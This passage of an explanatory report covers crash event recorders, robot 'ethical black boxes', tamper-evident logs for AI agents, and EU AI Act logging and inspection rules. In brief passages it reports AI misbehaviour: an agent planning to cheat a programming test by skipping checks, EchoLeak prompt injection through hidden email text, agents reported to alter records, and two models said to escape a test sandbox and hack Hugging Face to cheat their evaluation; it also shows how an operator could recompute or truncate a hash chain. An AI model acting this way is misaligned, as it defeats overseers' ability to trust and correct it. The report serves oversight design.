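The study first looked at real crashes. The 5-second recording missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. These figures may be too high, because the researchers assumed that steering had begun earlier if the wheel was already turned when the recording started. A driver who was only following a bend could therefore count as having begun to swerve.

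They then used data from volunteers' everyday driving to estimate how long a recording needed to be. Twenty seconds was enough for 90% of the cases in each group. Without intersection crashes, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

The study puts the typical time a car spends approaching and crossing an intersection at about 13 to 15 seconds, so 5 seconds captures roughly a third of it. NHTSA says 5 seconds captures less than 1% of that time, which can't be literally true. NHTSA probably meant that 5 seconds covers the whole manoeuvre in fewer than 1% of cases.

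SAE, the engineers' association, objected that the study measured what drivers do and did not test whether a longer recording would help investigators find the cause of a crash. This criticism is reasonable, since the study did not compare investigators' conclusions with and without the extra data. SAE also expected the additional seconds to show mostly steady driving, and General Motors considered the 8 seconds it already recorded more than enough. NHTSA could not estimate how many lives the change would save. The higher recording rate has a clearer advantage, because investigators often need to know whether a driver braked briefly or not at all.

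Timing will improve less than the new rate suggests. A reading labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the impact and the impact itself, and the new rule keeps that tolerance. Investigators will get a detailed sequence of brake readings but may still be unsure how it lines up with the speed readings.

### The delay of May 2026

The new requirement was due to apply to cars built from September 2027. SAE, Fiat Chrysler and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider. They said that many recorders would need more memory, as well as larger capacitors to save 20 seconds of data after a power failure, and that carmakers would have to redesign cars in the middle of production runs.

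NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gives carmakers more time. The requirement now applies to 25% of each large maker's recorder-equipped cars built in the year starting September 2028, 50% the next year, 75% the year after that, and all of them from September 2031. Small makers have until September 2032. NHTSA expects the delay to save the industry between $36 million and $90 million. It estimates that upgrading a recorder costs between $0.87 and $2.20, while the Alliance had earlier estimated an average of $5.40 per vehicle.

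The estimates differ partly because the rule sets only a minimum. The new recording needs about 1.3 kilobytes more memory per crash for the seven items the rule affects. General Motors calculated an increase of about 7.5 kilobytes, because its recorder stores 46 items from before a crash and the company prefers to record them all at the same rate.

Carmakers also warned that some of them might switch off their recorders if they could not meet the deadline. The law allows this because recorders are voluntary. NHTSA said in 2024 that it did not share this concern, but in 2026 it gave the same risk as a reason for the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the change and pointed out that full compliance would now come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set for issuing the rule.

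A similar rule for AI could have the same weakness. If logging standards applied only to hiring tools that already kept logs, a provider could avoid the standards by keeping no logs.

### Compulsory recorders in Europe

According to NHTSA, the EU has required recorders under UN Regulation 160 in new types of cars and vans since July 2022 and in all new cars and vans since July 2024. The regulation lists 23 compulsory items for the period before a crash, whereas the American list has 15 items in all. A later version of the regulation adds data on newer safety systems, but the minimum recording is still 5 seconds at two readings a second.

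European investigators will have more kinds of data than American ones, but over a shorter time. Several American commenters would have preferred the European approach. The National Transportation Safety Board supported the longer American recording but said investigators also need more data on driver assistance, since speed and braking alone may not show whether the driver or the car was in control. NHTSA replied that Congress had asked only about the length of the recording. Regulators are developing separate rules for self-driving cars on storing data about who or what was driving.

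The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation also requires recorder data to be anonymous, so the recorder may not store the full vehicle identification number or anything else that could identify the car or its owner. It must be impossible to switch the recorder off, and authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. The anonymity is most useful once many records are in a database, because police officers who read the recorder in a wrecked car already know whose car it is.

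### Who owns the data

Before 2015, no US federal law settled who owned a recorder's data, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015). The Act gives the data to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, allows other people to read the data only in five situations:

- A court or an administrative authority with jurisdiction authorises it.
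- The owner or lessee consents, for instance to a repair or to a subscription that describes how a company will retrieve and use the data.
- Federal vehicle safety or accident investigators need the data and do not disclose the owner's identity.
- Someone needs the data to decide whether a crash requires an emergency medical response, or to help provide one.
- Researchers use the data to study traffic safety, without identifying the owner or the car.

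An ordinary police officer needs consent or an order from a court or similar authority to read a driver's recorder, unless the purpose is to get medical help. Truck drivers, by contrast, must show their logs to an inspector on request. The Act's privacy section sets no penalty for reading the data without permission.

It is also unclear whether downloading the data counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment. Courts currently ask whether officials intruded on someone's property or violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. *Automobile Data Recorders and the Future of the Fourth Amendment* (Harper, 2020) suggests that these tests work poorly for crash recorders, and examines Justice Neil Gorsuch's proposal to base the decision on property rights. Under that approach, the ownership rule in the 2015 Act would presumably count in the driver's favour.

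### What an AI recorder would need

An unfair rejection by a hiring tool produces no measurable signal like the jolt of a car crash. A trigger based on software errors would miss it, because the software may have worked as its provider intended. Complaints could serve as a trigger, although many rejected applicants do not know that a machine scored them. The car recorder's trigger has a similar gap, since it detects harm to the car and its occupants much better than harm to a pedestrian.

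For a hiring tool, keeping every decision would probably be simpler than using a trigger. If each record takes 2 kilobytes, a tool that scores 1,000 applicants a day produces 2 megabytes of records a day, less than many phone photographs. A robot that records video would fill its memory much faster and might need a rolling buffer like a car's.

The right length of recording also depends on how faults arise. Twenty seconds covers most of what a driver does before a crash, but a hiring tool's scores may have become unfair after an update three weeks earlier. Each record would therefore need the model version and the date of the last change, along with the application, the score, the cut-off and any change a recruiter made. It should also show when part of the data is missing, as the clipping indicator does in cars. Longer records reduce privacy. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued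 that even 20 seconds would capture a lot of driving unrelated to the crash.

NHTSA's original proposal for reading tools would suit AI better than the rule it adopted. If a provider controls the program that turns stored data into a readable report, the report can omit data. With a published format, a regulator could write its own reader. Ownership of the log would be harder to settle than for cars, because the provider runs the AI system, the employer uses it and the log is about an applicant. If the law gave the log to the employer on the same terms as the 2015 Act, an inspector would usually need the employer's consent or an order to read it.

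### A routine check finds nothing

If a police officer stops a car that has never crashed and the owner agrees to a download, the recorder will contain no stored event, whether the owner drives carefully or at 160 km/h every day. The buffer will have overwritten the morning's driving, and Part 563 does not require the reading tool to show the buffer's contents. Even if the tool could show them, the officer would see at most 20 seconds of the car slowing down and standing at the roadside.

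The recorder is useful to accident investigators, who start from a known crash. Starting in 2010, NHTSA also used recorder data from many crashes to investigate unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The data helped it find the causes and supported recalls. A field official instead needs a record of ordinary operation, such as the one a tachograph keeps.

The official can't easily check that a car's recorder works either, because testing the trigger properly takes a crash. An AI tool that logs every decision would be easier to check, because the official could submit an invented application and see whether it appears in the log with the right time, score and model version. If the tool saved records only after complaints, an employer that had received none would have no records to show, even if the tool was scoring people badly.

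## Event recorders for robots and AI agents, 2017 to 2026

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the robot ethicist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an event recorder that continuously stores the robot's sensor readings and internal status. They argued that without such a record, investigators would struggle to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots. They called the box "ethical" because they considered it irresponsible to put robots among people without one.

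Engineers have since applied the idea of an event recorder to AI agents, which act through browsers, files and payment systems instead of motors. Unlike crash recorders in cars, these also record ordinary operation.

### The aviation model

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Early ones stored little more than the time, navigation data and control movements, while modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) puts their usual capacity at 17 to 25 hours, after which new data replace the oldest.

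Air accident investigators use recorder data to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. European law lets them use the information only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. A field official, however, may impose a penalty after reading a recorder, which gives operators more reason to falsify the record.

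Winfield and colleagues describe what a recorder would store on Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The data would include camera images, sound, touches on the screen, the robot's speech, its battery level, its Wi-Fi connection and its position in the room. It would also include the software's main decisions, the commands to the motors and the actual position of each joint. If an arm turned 70 degrees after a command to turn 30, an investigator would suspect the motor. If the command was for 70, the investigator would look at the software or the sensor readings behind the decision.

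The same paper describes an invented case in which an elderly woman falls in her kitchen and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, which its fall detection needed, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The recorder also shows faulty sensor readings but not their cause, which the investigators trace to a cleaner who wiped the whole robot with disinfectant every week.

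### A draft standard and a staged accident

By 2022 the researchers had built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, then published a draft standard that anyone could use without paying a fee. It has three types of record:

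- One record identifies the robot and its maker, and gives the name and contact details of a responsible person.
- Another states how many operational records the memory holds, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- The remaining records hold the operational data, such as sensor readings, motor positions and decisions.

A field official with no knowledge of robotics could use the first two to find out whom to call and whether the recorder has stored anything that day. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behavior. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest, as in a car's rolling buffer. In the draft's example, the memory holds two months of records.

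The draft has two weaknesses as a basis for inspection. Apart from times and a checksum, all the operational data are optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, so a maker could comply with the standard and leave out the most useful information. The checksum is not cryptographic, so it would reveal accidental damage but not deliberate edits.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a February 2024 trial of a recorder in a staged accident. The robot was an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift heavy objects. Every second, it sent 12 readings to a laptop over Bluetooth. Volunteers acted out a warehouse scene in which a worker wearing the exoskeleton scuffled with his supervisor, ignored advice to take a break, and was later found unconscious after a box had fallen on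 his face. Two investigators who had not seen the scene interviewed the volunteers and read the data.

The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, because every reading had dropped to zero. They could not determine whether the worker had pushed his supervisor. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault had prevented the recorder from storing the muscle sensor readings.

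Winfield and colleagues call the recorded zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but later concede that a broken recorder could produce the same zeros. They recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working. The investigators were right about the power loss, since the organisers had cut the power on purpose, but one staged accident can't show how often zeros would mislead people.

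The investigators also found the data hard to understand and wanted software to plot or replay them. They warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. Both problems would be worse for a field official, who has less time and may have no expert to ask.

### What an AI agent's record must hold

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need to know after an AI agent causes harm. The cause may lie in how the developer built the system, for example in its training data, or in the circumstances, such as a misleading web page or a tool that was not working. The agent itself may also have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen badly, or carried out a good plan incorrectly. Often several of these causes combine.

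An agent usually consists of one or more AI models and ordinary code called scaffolding. The scaffolding assembles the text the model receives, passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of each component separately. For example, if a program produces 40 lines of error messages and the scaffolding passes only the last ten to the model, an investigator who saw only the program's output and the model's reply would think the model had ignored the first 30.

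The model's own log should include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents the agent retrieved, the model's written reasoning and its actions. The reasoning can reveal cheating, as it did when OpenAI found one agent's plan to cheat on a programming test by skipping the checks on its code. But the written reasoning does not always reflect how the model actually reached its answer, so an investigator can't assume it is a true account.

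Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what belongs in an incident report and what companies should keep in case investigators ask:

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant parts of the log, without sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, public documentation, and settings such as the degree of randomness | Technical documentation and a list of changes in each version |
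| Tools | Name, version, possible actions and access requirements | Each call, result and error, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

The tool's state is easy to forget. If an agent buys the wrong item, for example, it matters whether the item was already in the cart when the agent opened the page.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending it if an investigation begins. Logs from riskier uses, such as making purchases, could be kept longer from the start. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep logs for 30 days by default and for up to two years for violations of its usage rules. Some approved business customers could arrange for no storage at all. Thirty days can be too short. For example, if an agent pays the wrong account on 1 March and the supplier sends a reminder on 10 April, the log will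 already have been deleted.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can learn without the logs. An attacker could use prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email to make Copilot reveal confidential data even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices don't show whether Copilot misidentified the hidden text as a request from the user or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway, and those failures may need different fixes.

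### A payment to the wrong account

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) discusses a case in which a financial assistant makes an unauthorised transaction. The possible causes it lists include corrupted training data, a corrupted document store, prompt injection, a model update and weak checks on the payment tool.

An investigator can narrow down the cause by finding the first log entry that contains the wrong account number:

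| First entry with the wrong number | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The user made a mistake |
| The supplier's details in the firm's database | The details were out of date, or someone had changed them |
| The email with the invoice | The invoice was forged, or the email contained a prompt injection |
| The payment that the model proposed | The model miscopied or invented the number |
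| The order that the scaffolding sent to the bank | The scaffolding changed the number |
| The bank's confirmation | The fault was at the bank |

If the number first appears in the email, the investigator also has to read it. A convincing forged invoice would fool many human bookkeepers, but an agent that obeys white text on a white background has a different problem, because it treats the contents of a document as instructions.

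If the wrong number first appears in the model's proposed payment, the log shows where the error arose but not why. The list of changes may show that the provider had replaced the model the day before. The investigator could then run the same inputs several times on both versions and compare how often each gets the number wrong. Tracing the error to bad training data would be much harder and require access that a field official doesn't have.

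Other entries show why nothing stopped the payment. If the firm requires a person to approve any payment to a new account, the log should show whether the agent asked for approval and what the approver saw. If the approver saw only "Pay invoice, €1,840", the approval was genuine, but the approver could not have noticed the wrong account.

A field official could do the first part of this in a few minutes, since it only means searching for a number. It works only if the log contains what the model read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the complete text assembled for the model exists only briefly and that systems rarely save it.

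### A hash chain with three entries

The log is useful as evidence only if an investigator can tell whether someone has changed it. Several recorder designs from 2026 use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash. Real systems use methods such as SHA-256, but a simpler rule shows how the chain works. It adds ten times the previous hash to the payment amount, divides the sum by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses zero.

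| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €120 | 120 + 10 × 0 = 120 | 23 |
| 2 | €1,840 | 1,840 + 10 × 23 = 2,070 | 33 |
| 3 | €75 | 75 + 10 × 33 = 405 | 17 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment to €184. The calculation gives 184 + 230 = 414, which leaves a remainder of 26, but the log still has 33. The forger can replace 33 with 26, but then the third entry is wrong, because 75 + 260 = 335, which leaves a remainder of 44, and the log has 17. If the forger changes that to 44 as well, the whole log is consistent again.

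Changing an entry therefore breaks the chain from that point on, but someone who controls the whole file can recalculate all the later hashes in moments. Only someone who had kept a copy of the original last hash, 17, would notice.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still have the correct hashes, 23 and 33, and don't show that a third ever existed. Again, a person who knew that the last hash should be 17 would notice the deletion.

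Designers keep copies of recent hashes on a system that the operator does not control. A copy of the hash reveals a change but can't restore the original entry, so someone other than the operator also needs a copy of the entries. Entries written since the last copy are still unprotected.

### The recorder designs of 2026

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder of this kind and tested it. For each action, it stores eight kinds of information:

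- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that the system applied to it, and the result
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- the effects of the command
- the sources that the agent had used
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- any other agent that had delegated the task

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning by design. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the reasoning varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that contracts may forbid logging it. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep it. Leaving it out would do little harm in the case of the wrong payment, because an investigator can trace the account number without it. The omission would matter more for EchoLeak, because it is still unclear how the assistant interpreted the hidden text.

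The recorder links its entries in a hash chain and also seals them in groups of 100. It combines the hashes of each group in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry belongs to the group, the operator needs to supply only seven other hashes and none of the other 99 entries. The recorder then publishes a hash for each group on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

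To test these protections, the researchers edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the end of the log, where no later entry depended on the hash. Sealing the entries in groups revealed all the edits and deletions. Only the published hashes revealed a complete alternative log with consistent hashes, like the one in which the forger changed 17 to 44.

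The recorder needs little time or storage. Each entry took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, so an agent that acted once a second would produce about 44 megabytes a day. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Both prices assume particular fees and exchange rates. A regulator could also receive the hashes directly, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a trusted log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on one in advance.

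These tests provide little evidence about real incidents. The tampering tests used logs produced by a program that imitated an agent. The only real agent activity was 38 actions from five programming tasks, used to check the recorder's speed and storage.

They also tested how easily an investigator could search the log, but they planted the faults and wrote the searches themselves. In one test, a keyword search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry. An investigator who did not already know what had gone wrong would probably gain less from searching by field.

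*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that can also replay an agent's run using stored responses from its tools. Simply running the agent again would be a new experiment, because the model or web pages may have changed. The report contains no experiments of its own and refers to an earlier paper for an evaluation.

If the recorder fails, NovaFabric by default logs the error and lets the agent carry on. Most businesses would probably prefer this, since a logging fault won't stop their work, but it could be a problem for inspectors because it gives a dishonest operator an excuse for gaps in the record. A law could require agents that handle money to stop when their recorder stops.

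*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), from the software company JFrog, proposes a signed statement that links each program change to the logs of the agents that made it. A company's release system can then refuse any change without a statement, so missing records can block an operator's release. Kainan and Hershman do not report on the system in operation. They want companies to be able to find out which model made a change, but the field for the model is optional in their format.

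### Who writes the log

The main objection to all these designs is that the operator's own software writes the log. The hashes can show that nobody changed the log later, but they can't show whether the software left out a payment or invented an approval when it wrote the log.

The designers largely accept this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a position paper without tests, warns that a compromised system could replace a damaging message with a harmless one before calculating the hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it. AI agents, as well as the operator, could forge records. According to Brömme, investigators of a 2026 incident reported that agents had tried to alter records.

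The usual reply is that the operator should neither build the recorder nor read its data, and that two different parties should do those jobs. Airlines don't write the software in their flight recorders, and government investigators read the data after a crash. For an AI agent, a practical place for an independent recorder is a gateway between the agent and its tools. If only the gateway has the password for the firm's bank account, the agent can't make a payment without going through it. The gateway also records the payment order the bank received, regardless of what the agent's own log contains.

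A gateway records less of what comes before the order, such as the documents and instructions the model received. It records nothing if the agent reaches the bank another way. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that hardware attestation could show that the gateway is running the right program, but they have not built this.

Hiring an outside company is not enough to make a recorder independent, since some American providers of electronic logs for truck drivers allegedly falsified the logs for their carrier customers. A regulator would have to approve AI recorders or choose who runs them, and should keep its own copies of the hashes.

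Reading the recorder without the manufacturer's help is also difficult. In a 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues propose that an independent investigator lead a team that includes independent experts and one of the manufacturer's engineers. They include the engineer because the others may need help with the robot and its data. An open format would make investigators less dependent on the manufacturer.

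A field official can partly check for missing entries without trusting the recorder, because many of an agent's actions leave traces elsewhere. The official could pick payments at random from the firm's bank statement and look for each one in the log. If the log leaves out 5% of payments, a sample of 10 has about a 40% chance of including at least one missing payment, and a sample of 50 has a 92% chance. The bank normally has no reason to help the firm hide a payment. For a hiring tool, the official could check the log against the emails applicants received when they applied.

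### Privacy and deletion

A log detailed enough to explain an accident also contains a lot of personal information. In the invented case of the elderly woman, the investigators could read where she and her visitors had been in her flat for the previous 24 hours. A recorder on a robot like Pepper would also store pictures and sound from her home. An office agent's log may include private emails, customers' bank details or employees' medical information.

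The designers try to limit who can read the recorded content. Brömme recommends keeping it in the company's own protected storage and sending only hashes outside. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the operator can encrypt each entry with a separate key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand then gets three keys and can't read the other entries. This restriction works only while the operator cooperates voluntarily, because all the keys in a group come from one group key. Anyone who obtains the group key, for instance through a court order, can read the entire group.

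Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can in some cases demand that a company erase their data. Deleting an entry from an ordinary hash chain would break the chain at that point. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by keeping the encrypted content outside the chain. The operator can make the content unreadable by destroying the key, and the hashes will still match. An inspector would then see, for example, that the agent used its payment tool at 14:05 but not whom it paid.

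To erase a single entry, the operator has to destroy both its key and the group key, because the entry's key can be recreated from the group key. Before destroying the group key, the operator has to save the keys for the other entries in another form. Even then, the time and the name of the tool remain readable, and someone who guessed the erased content exactly could confirm the guess by calculating its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this erasure satisfies the GDPR, which they say depends partly on whether the remaining data can be linked to a person.

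A routine inspection would rarely require much private information. The official could use the times, tool names and hashes to check that the recorder was working and the log was intact, and ask for the keys to a few entries only if something looked wrong.

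## Logs and inspection powers in AI law, 2021 to 2026

The event recorders that researchers have designed for robots and AI agents are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will make logging compulsory, but only for high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

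Inspectors received most of their powers in August 2026, but the duty to log starts only in December 2027. Until then, an official can visit an employer unannounced and find a hiring tool that lawfully has no log.

### What a system must record

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to recognising when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

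The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. An official with no technical training could check a log for those four items.

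The Act has no such list for a hiring tool. The appliedAI Institute says the Act "does not provide specific guidance on what concrete data should be recorded", so the provider must decide whether a score of 41, a cut-off of 60 and the model version belong in the log. By contrast, the American rule on crash recorders lists 15 items and sets how often the recorder must take readings.

Article 12 also concerns the system's ability to log events. It does not explicitly require anyone to leave logging switched on, although deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. An official should therefore check that the tool is actually writing entries, not just that it has a logging function.

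### Who keeps the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to do so, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. Article 21 also requires providers to give an authority access to the logs they control if the authority states its reasons.

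In the imagined visit to an employer, the hiring tool runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor probably controls the log. The official would then have to request it from the vendor, possibly through an authority in another country, and conduct the inspection by correspondence instead of on site.

A third company may hold part of the record. Many hiring tools send résumés to a language model that another firm built and runs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study with a partner bank, describes how hard it can be for the tool's provider to get the model's maker to supply the technical information it needs. For example, if the maker updates the model without changing its name, the tool's log could show the same version before and after the update.

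The six-month minimum can also be too short. Suppose an update on 10 January 2028 makes a tool give lower scores to people with career breaks, and the employer notices only on 1 March 2029, after a complaint. If the vendor keeps logs for only six months, they go back to about 1 September 2028. The entries from just before and after the update, which would have shown the change in scores, no longer exist. By comparison, German shops must keep their till data for eight years.

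### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The definition, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
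- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A hiring tool that illegally discriminates can therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, though someone has to notice the discrimination first.

The provider must report an incident once it has established that the AI system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*.

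The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for software because a vendor's natural reaction to a faulty model is to replace it the same evening, and an official who arrived the next day would be testing a different system.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines incidents more narrowly. As signed in September 2025, it requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but not a biased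 hiring tool.

An event in July 2026 fits neither definition well. Stan reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in other software, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Nobody appears to have been hurt. The event would probably meet the EU definition only if the damage to Hugging Face counted as serious harm to property. California's clause on loss of control requires a death or injury, and its clause on deception would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models is broader and includes serious cyberattacks.

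The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for incident reports in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for adopters, and should make reports from different countries easier to compare. It standardises the reports but not the logs behind them, so two reports could look alike even if one is based on a complete record and the other on an employee's memory.

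Field officials would find incident reports most useful for choosing whom to visit, much as American inspectors use carriers' crash records. Incident reports would work poorly as the only method, because a company that doesn't look for discrimination will have none to report.

### What inspectors may do

The European Commission's *Article 74* brings AI systems under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on checking products after they go on sale. That law gives authorities powers over "economic operators", such as manufacturers and importers. Article 74 extends the term to everyone the AI Act covers, so an official may inspect the employer that uses a hiring tool as well as the vendor that made it.

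The table shows the main powers and whether they involve privileged access.

| Power | Source and wording | Privileged access? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the product as a customer would | 2019 regulation, Article 14(4)(j): "acquire product samples, including under a cover identity" | No |
| Visit without warning | 2019 regulation, Article 14(4)(d): "unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products" | No, if the official only watches and tries out the system |
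| Do either of these from a distance | AI Act, Article 74(5): "remotely, as appropriate" | No, if the official uses an ordinary account |
| Read the log | AI Act, Article 21 | The log isn't public, but the provider must show it on request |
| Obtain documents and data | AI Act, Article 74(12): "full access" to documentation and to "training, validation and testing data sets" | Yes |
| Read the source code | AI Act, Article 74(13): "upon a reasoned request" | Yes |

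The power to use a cover identity may be the most useful one for inspecting AI. An official could subscribe to a hiring tool in the name of an invented company and send it test résumés, and the vendor would have no reason to treat the account differently. Volkswagen's software detected the official test from the way the car moved, but a provider can't easily program a system to detect an inspector who looks like any other customer. However, the official would be testing the tool with its standard settings, while a real employer may have chosen a different cut-off or added its own instructions.

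The 2019 regulation also lets authorities reverse-engineer their samples. This makes sense for a toaster, which an engineer can take apart, but a subscriber to an online hiring tool receives only scores and so has little to reverse-engineer.

Remote inspection solves the problem that the model is usually not at the site being inspected, but Article 74 does not specify how it should work. An authority could use an ordinary account or ask the vendor for a technical connection, which the Act mentions for access to documents and datasets. A connection made specially for inspectors would be faster, but the vendor would know who was asking.

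The Act lets an authority see source code only if this is necessary to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". A field official will almost never reach that stage. Putting tests and documents before code suits spot inspection well, since most of the useful early steps need no programmer.

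National law may still delay an official. The 2019 regulation lets each country decide whether its authority uses these powers directly, works through another public body or first asks a court for approval. Officials may therefore need court approval for an unannounced visit in some countries but not in others.

The responsible authority also depends on where the AI is used. The financial supervisor oversees a bank's AI system only where it is directly connected with financial services. It is therefore responsible for a system that assesses loans, while the general AI authority is presumably responsible for one that sorts the bank's job applications. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, oversee AI in policing, border control and the courts. The authorities that already inspect lifts and toys normally oversee the AI in those products.

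### What applies now

The EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, three weeks before they were due to start, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* give this timetable:

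| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, for example on emotion recognition in workplaces |
| 2 August 2026 | Market surveillance powers, transparency rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, including logs for hiring tools |
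| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for AI in the products in Annex I |

The delay also affects Articles 73 and 74. Both have applied since August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. Article 73's duty to report incidents and Article 74's special access to datasets and source code therefore appear to cover no systems until December 2027.

Officials can already check some of the other rules without privileged access, because a violation is visible in a single case. A chatbot must make clear that it is an AI system unless this is obvious, and an official can check this by opening a shop's website. Emotion recognition at work is banned except for medical or safety reasons, and an official who visits a call centre can see whether a supervisor's screen shows each employee's mood.

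Many systems will still have no log after December 2027. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. An official who finds a tool without a log will need to know when it first went on sale and how it has changed since, which is hard to establish for a product updated every week. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool looks like a significant change, but the provider might call it routine maintenance.

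Different rules will apply to most robots. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the main rules for high-risk AI, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation. These should include record-keeping and incident reports, and should apply by 2 August 2028.

### Who can carry out inspections

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August it has also supervised AI systems built on such a model by the model's developer or another company in its corporate group, and AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, with some exceptions. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, but a national authority would still supervise the employers that used the tool.

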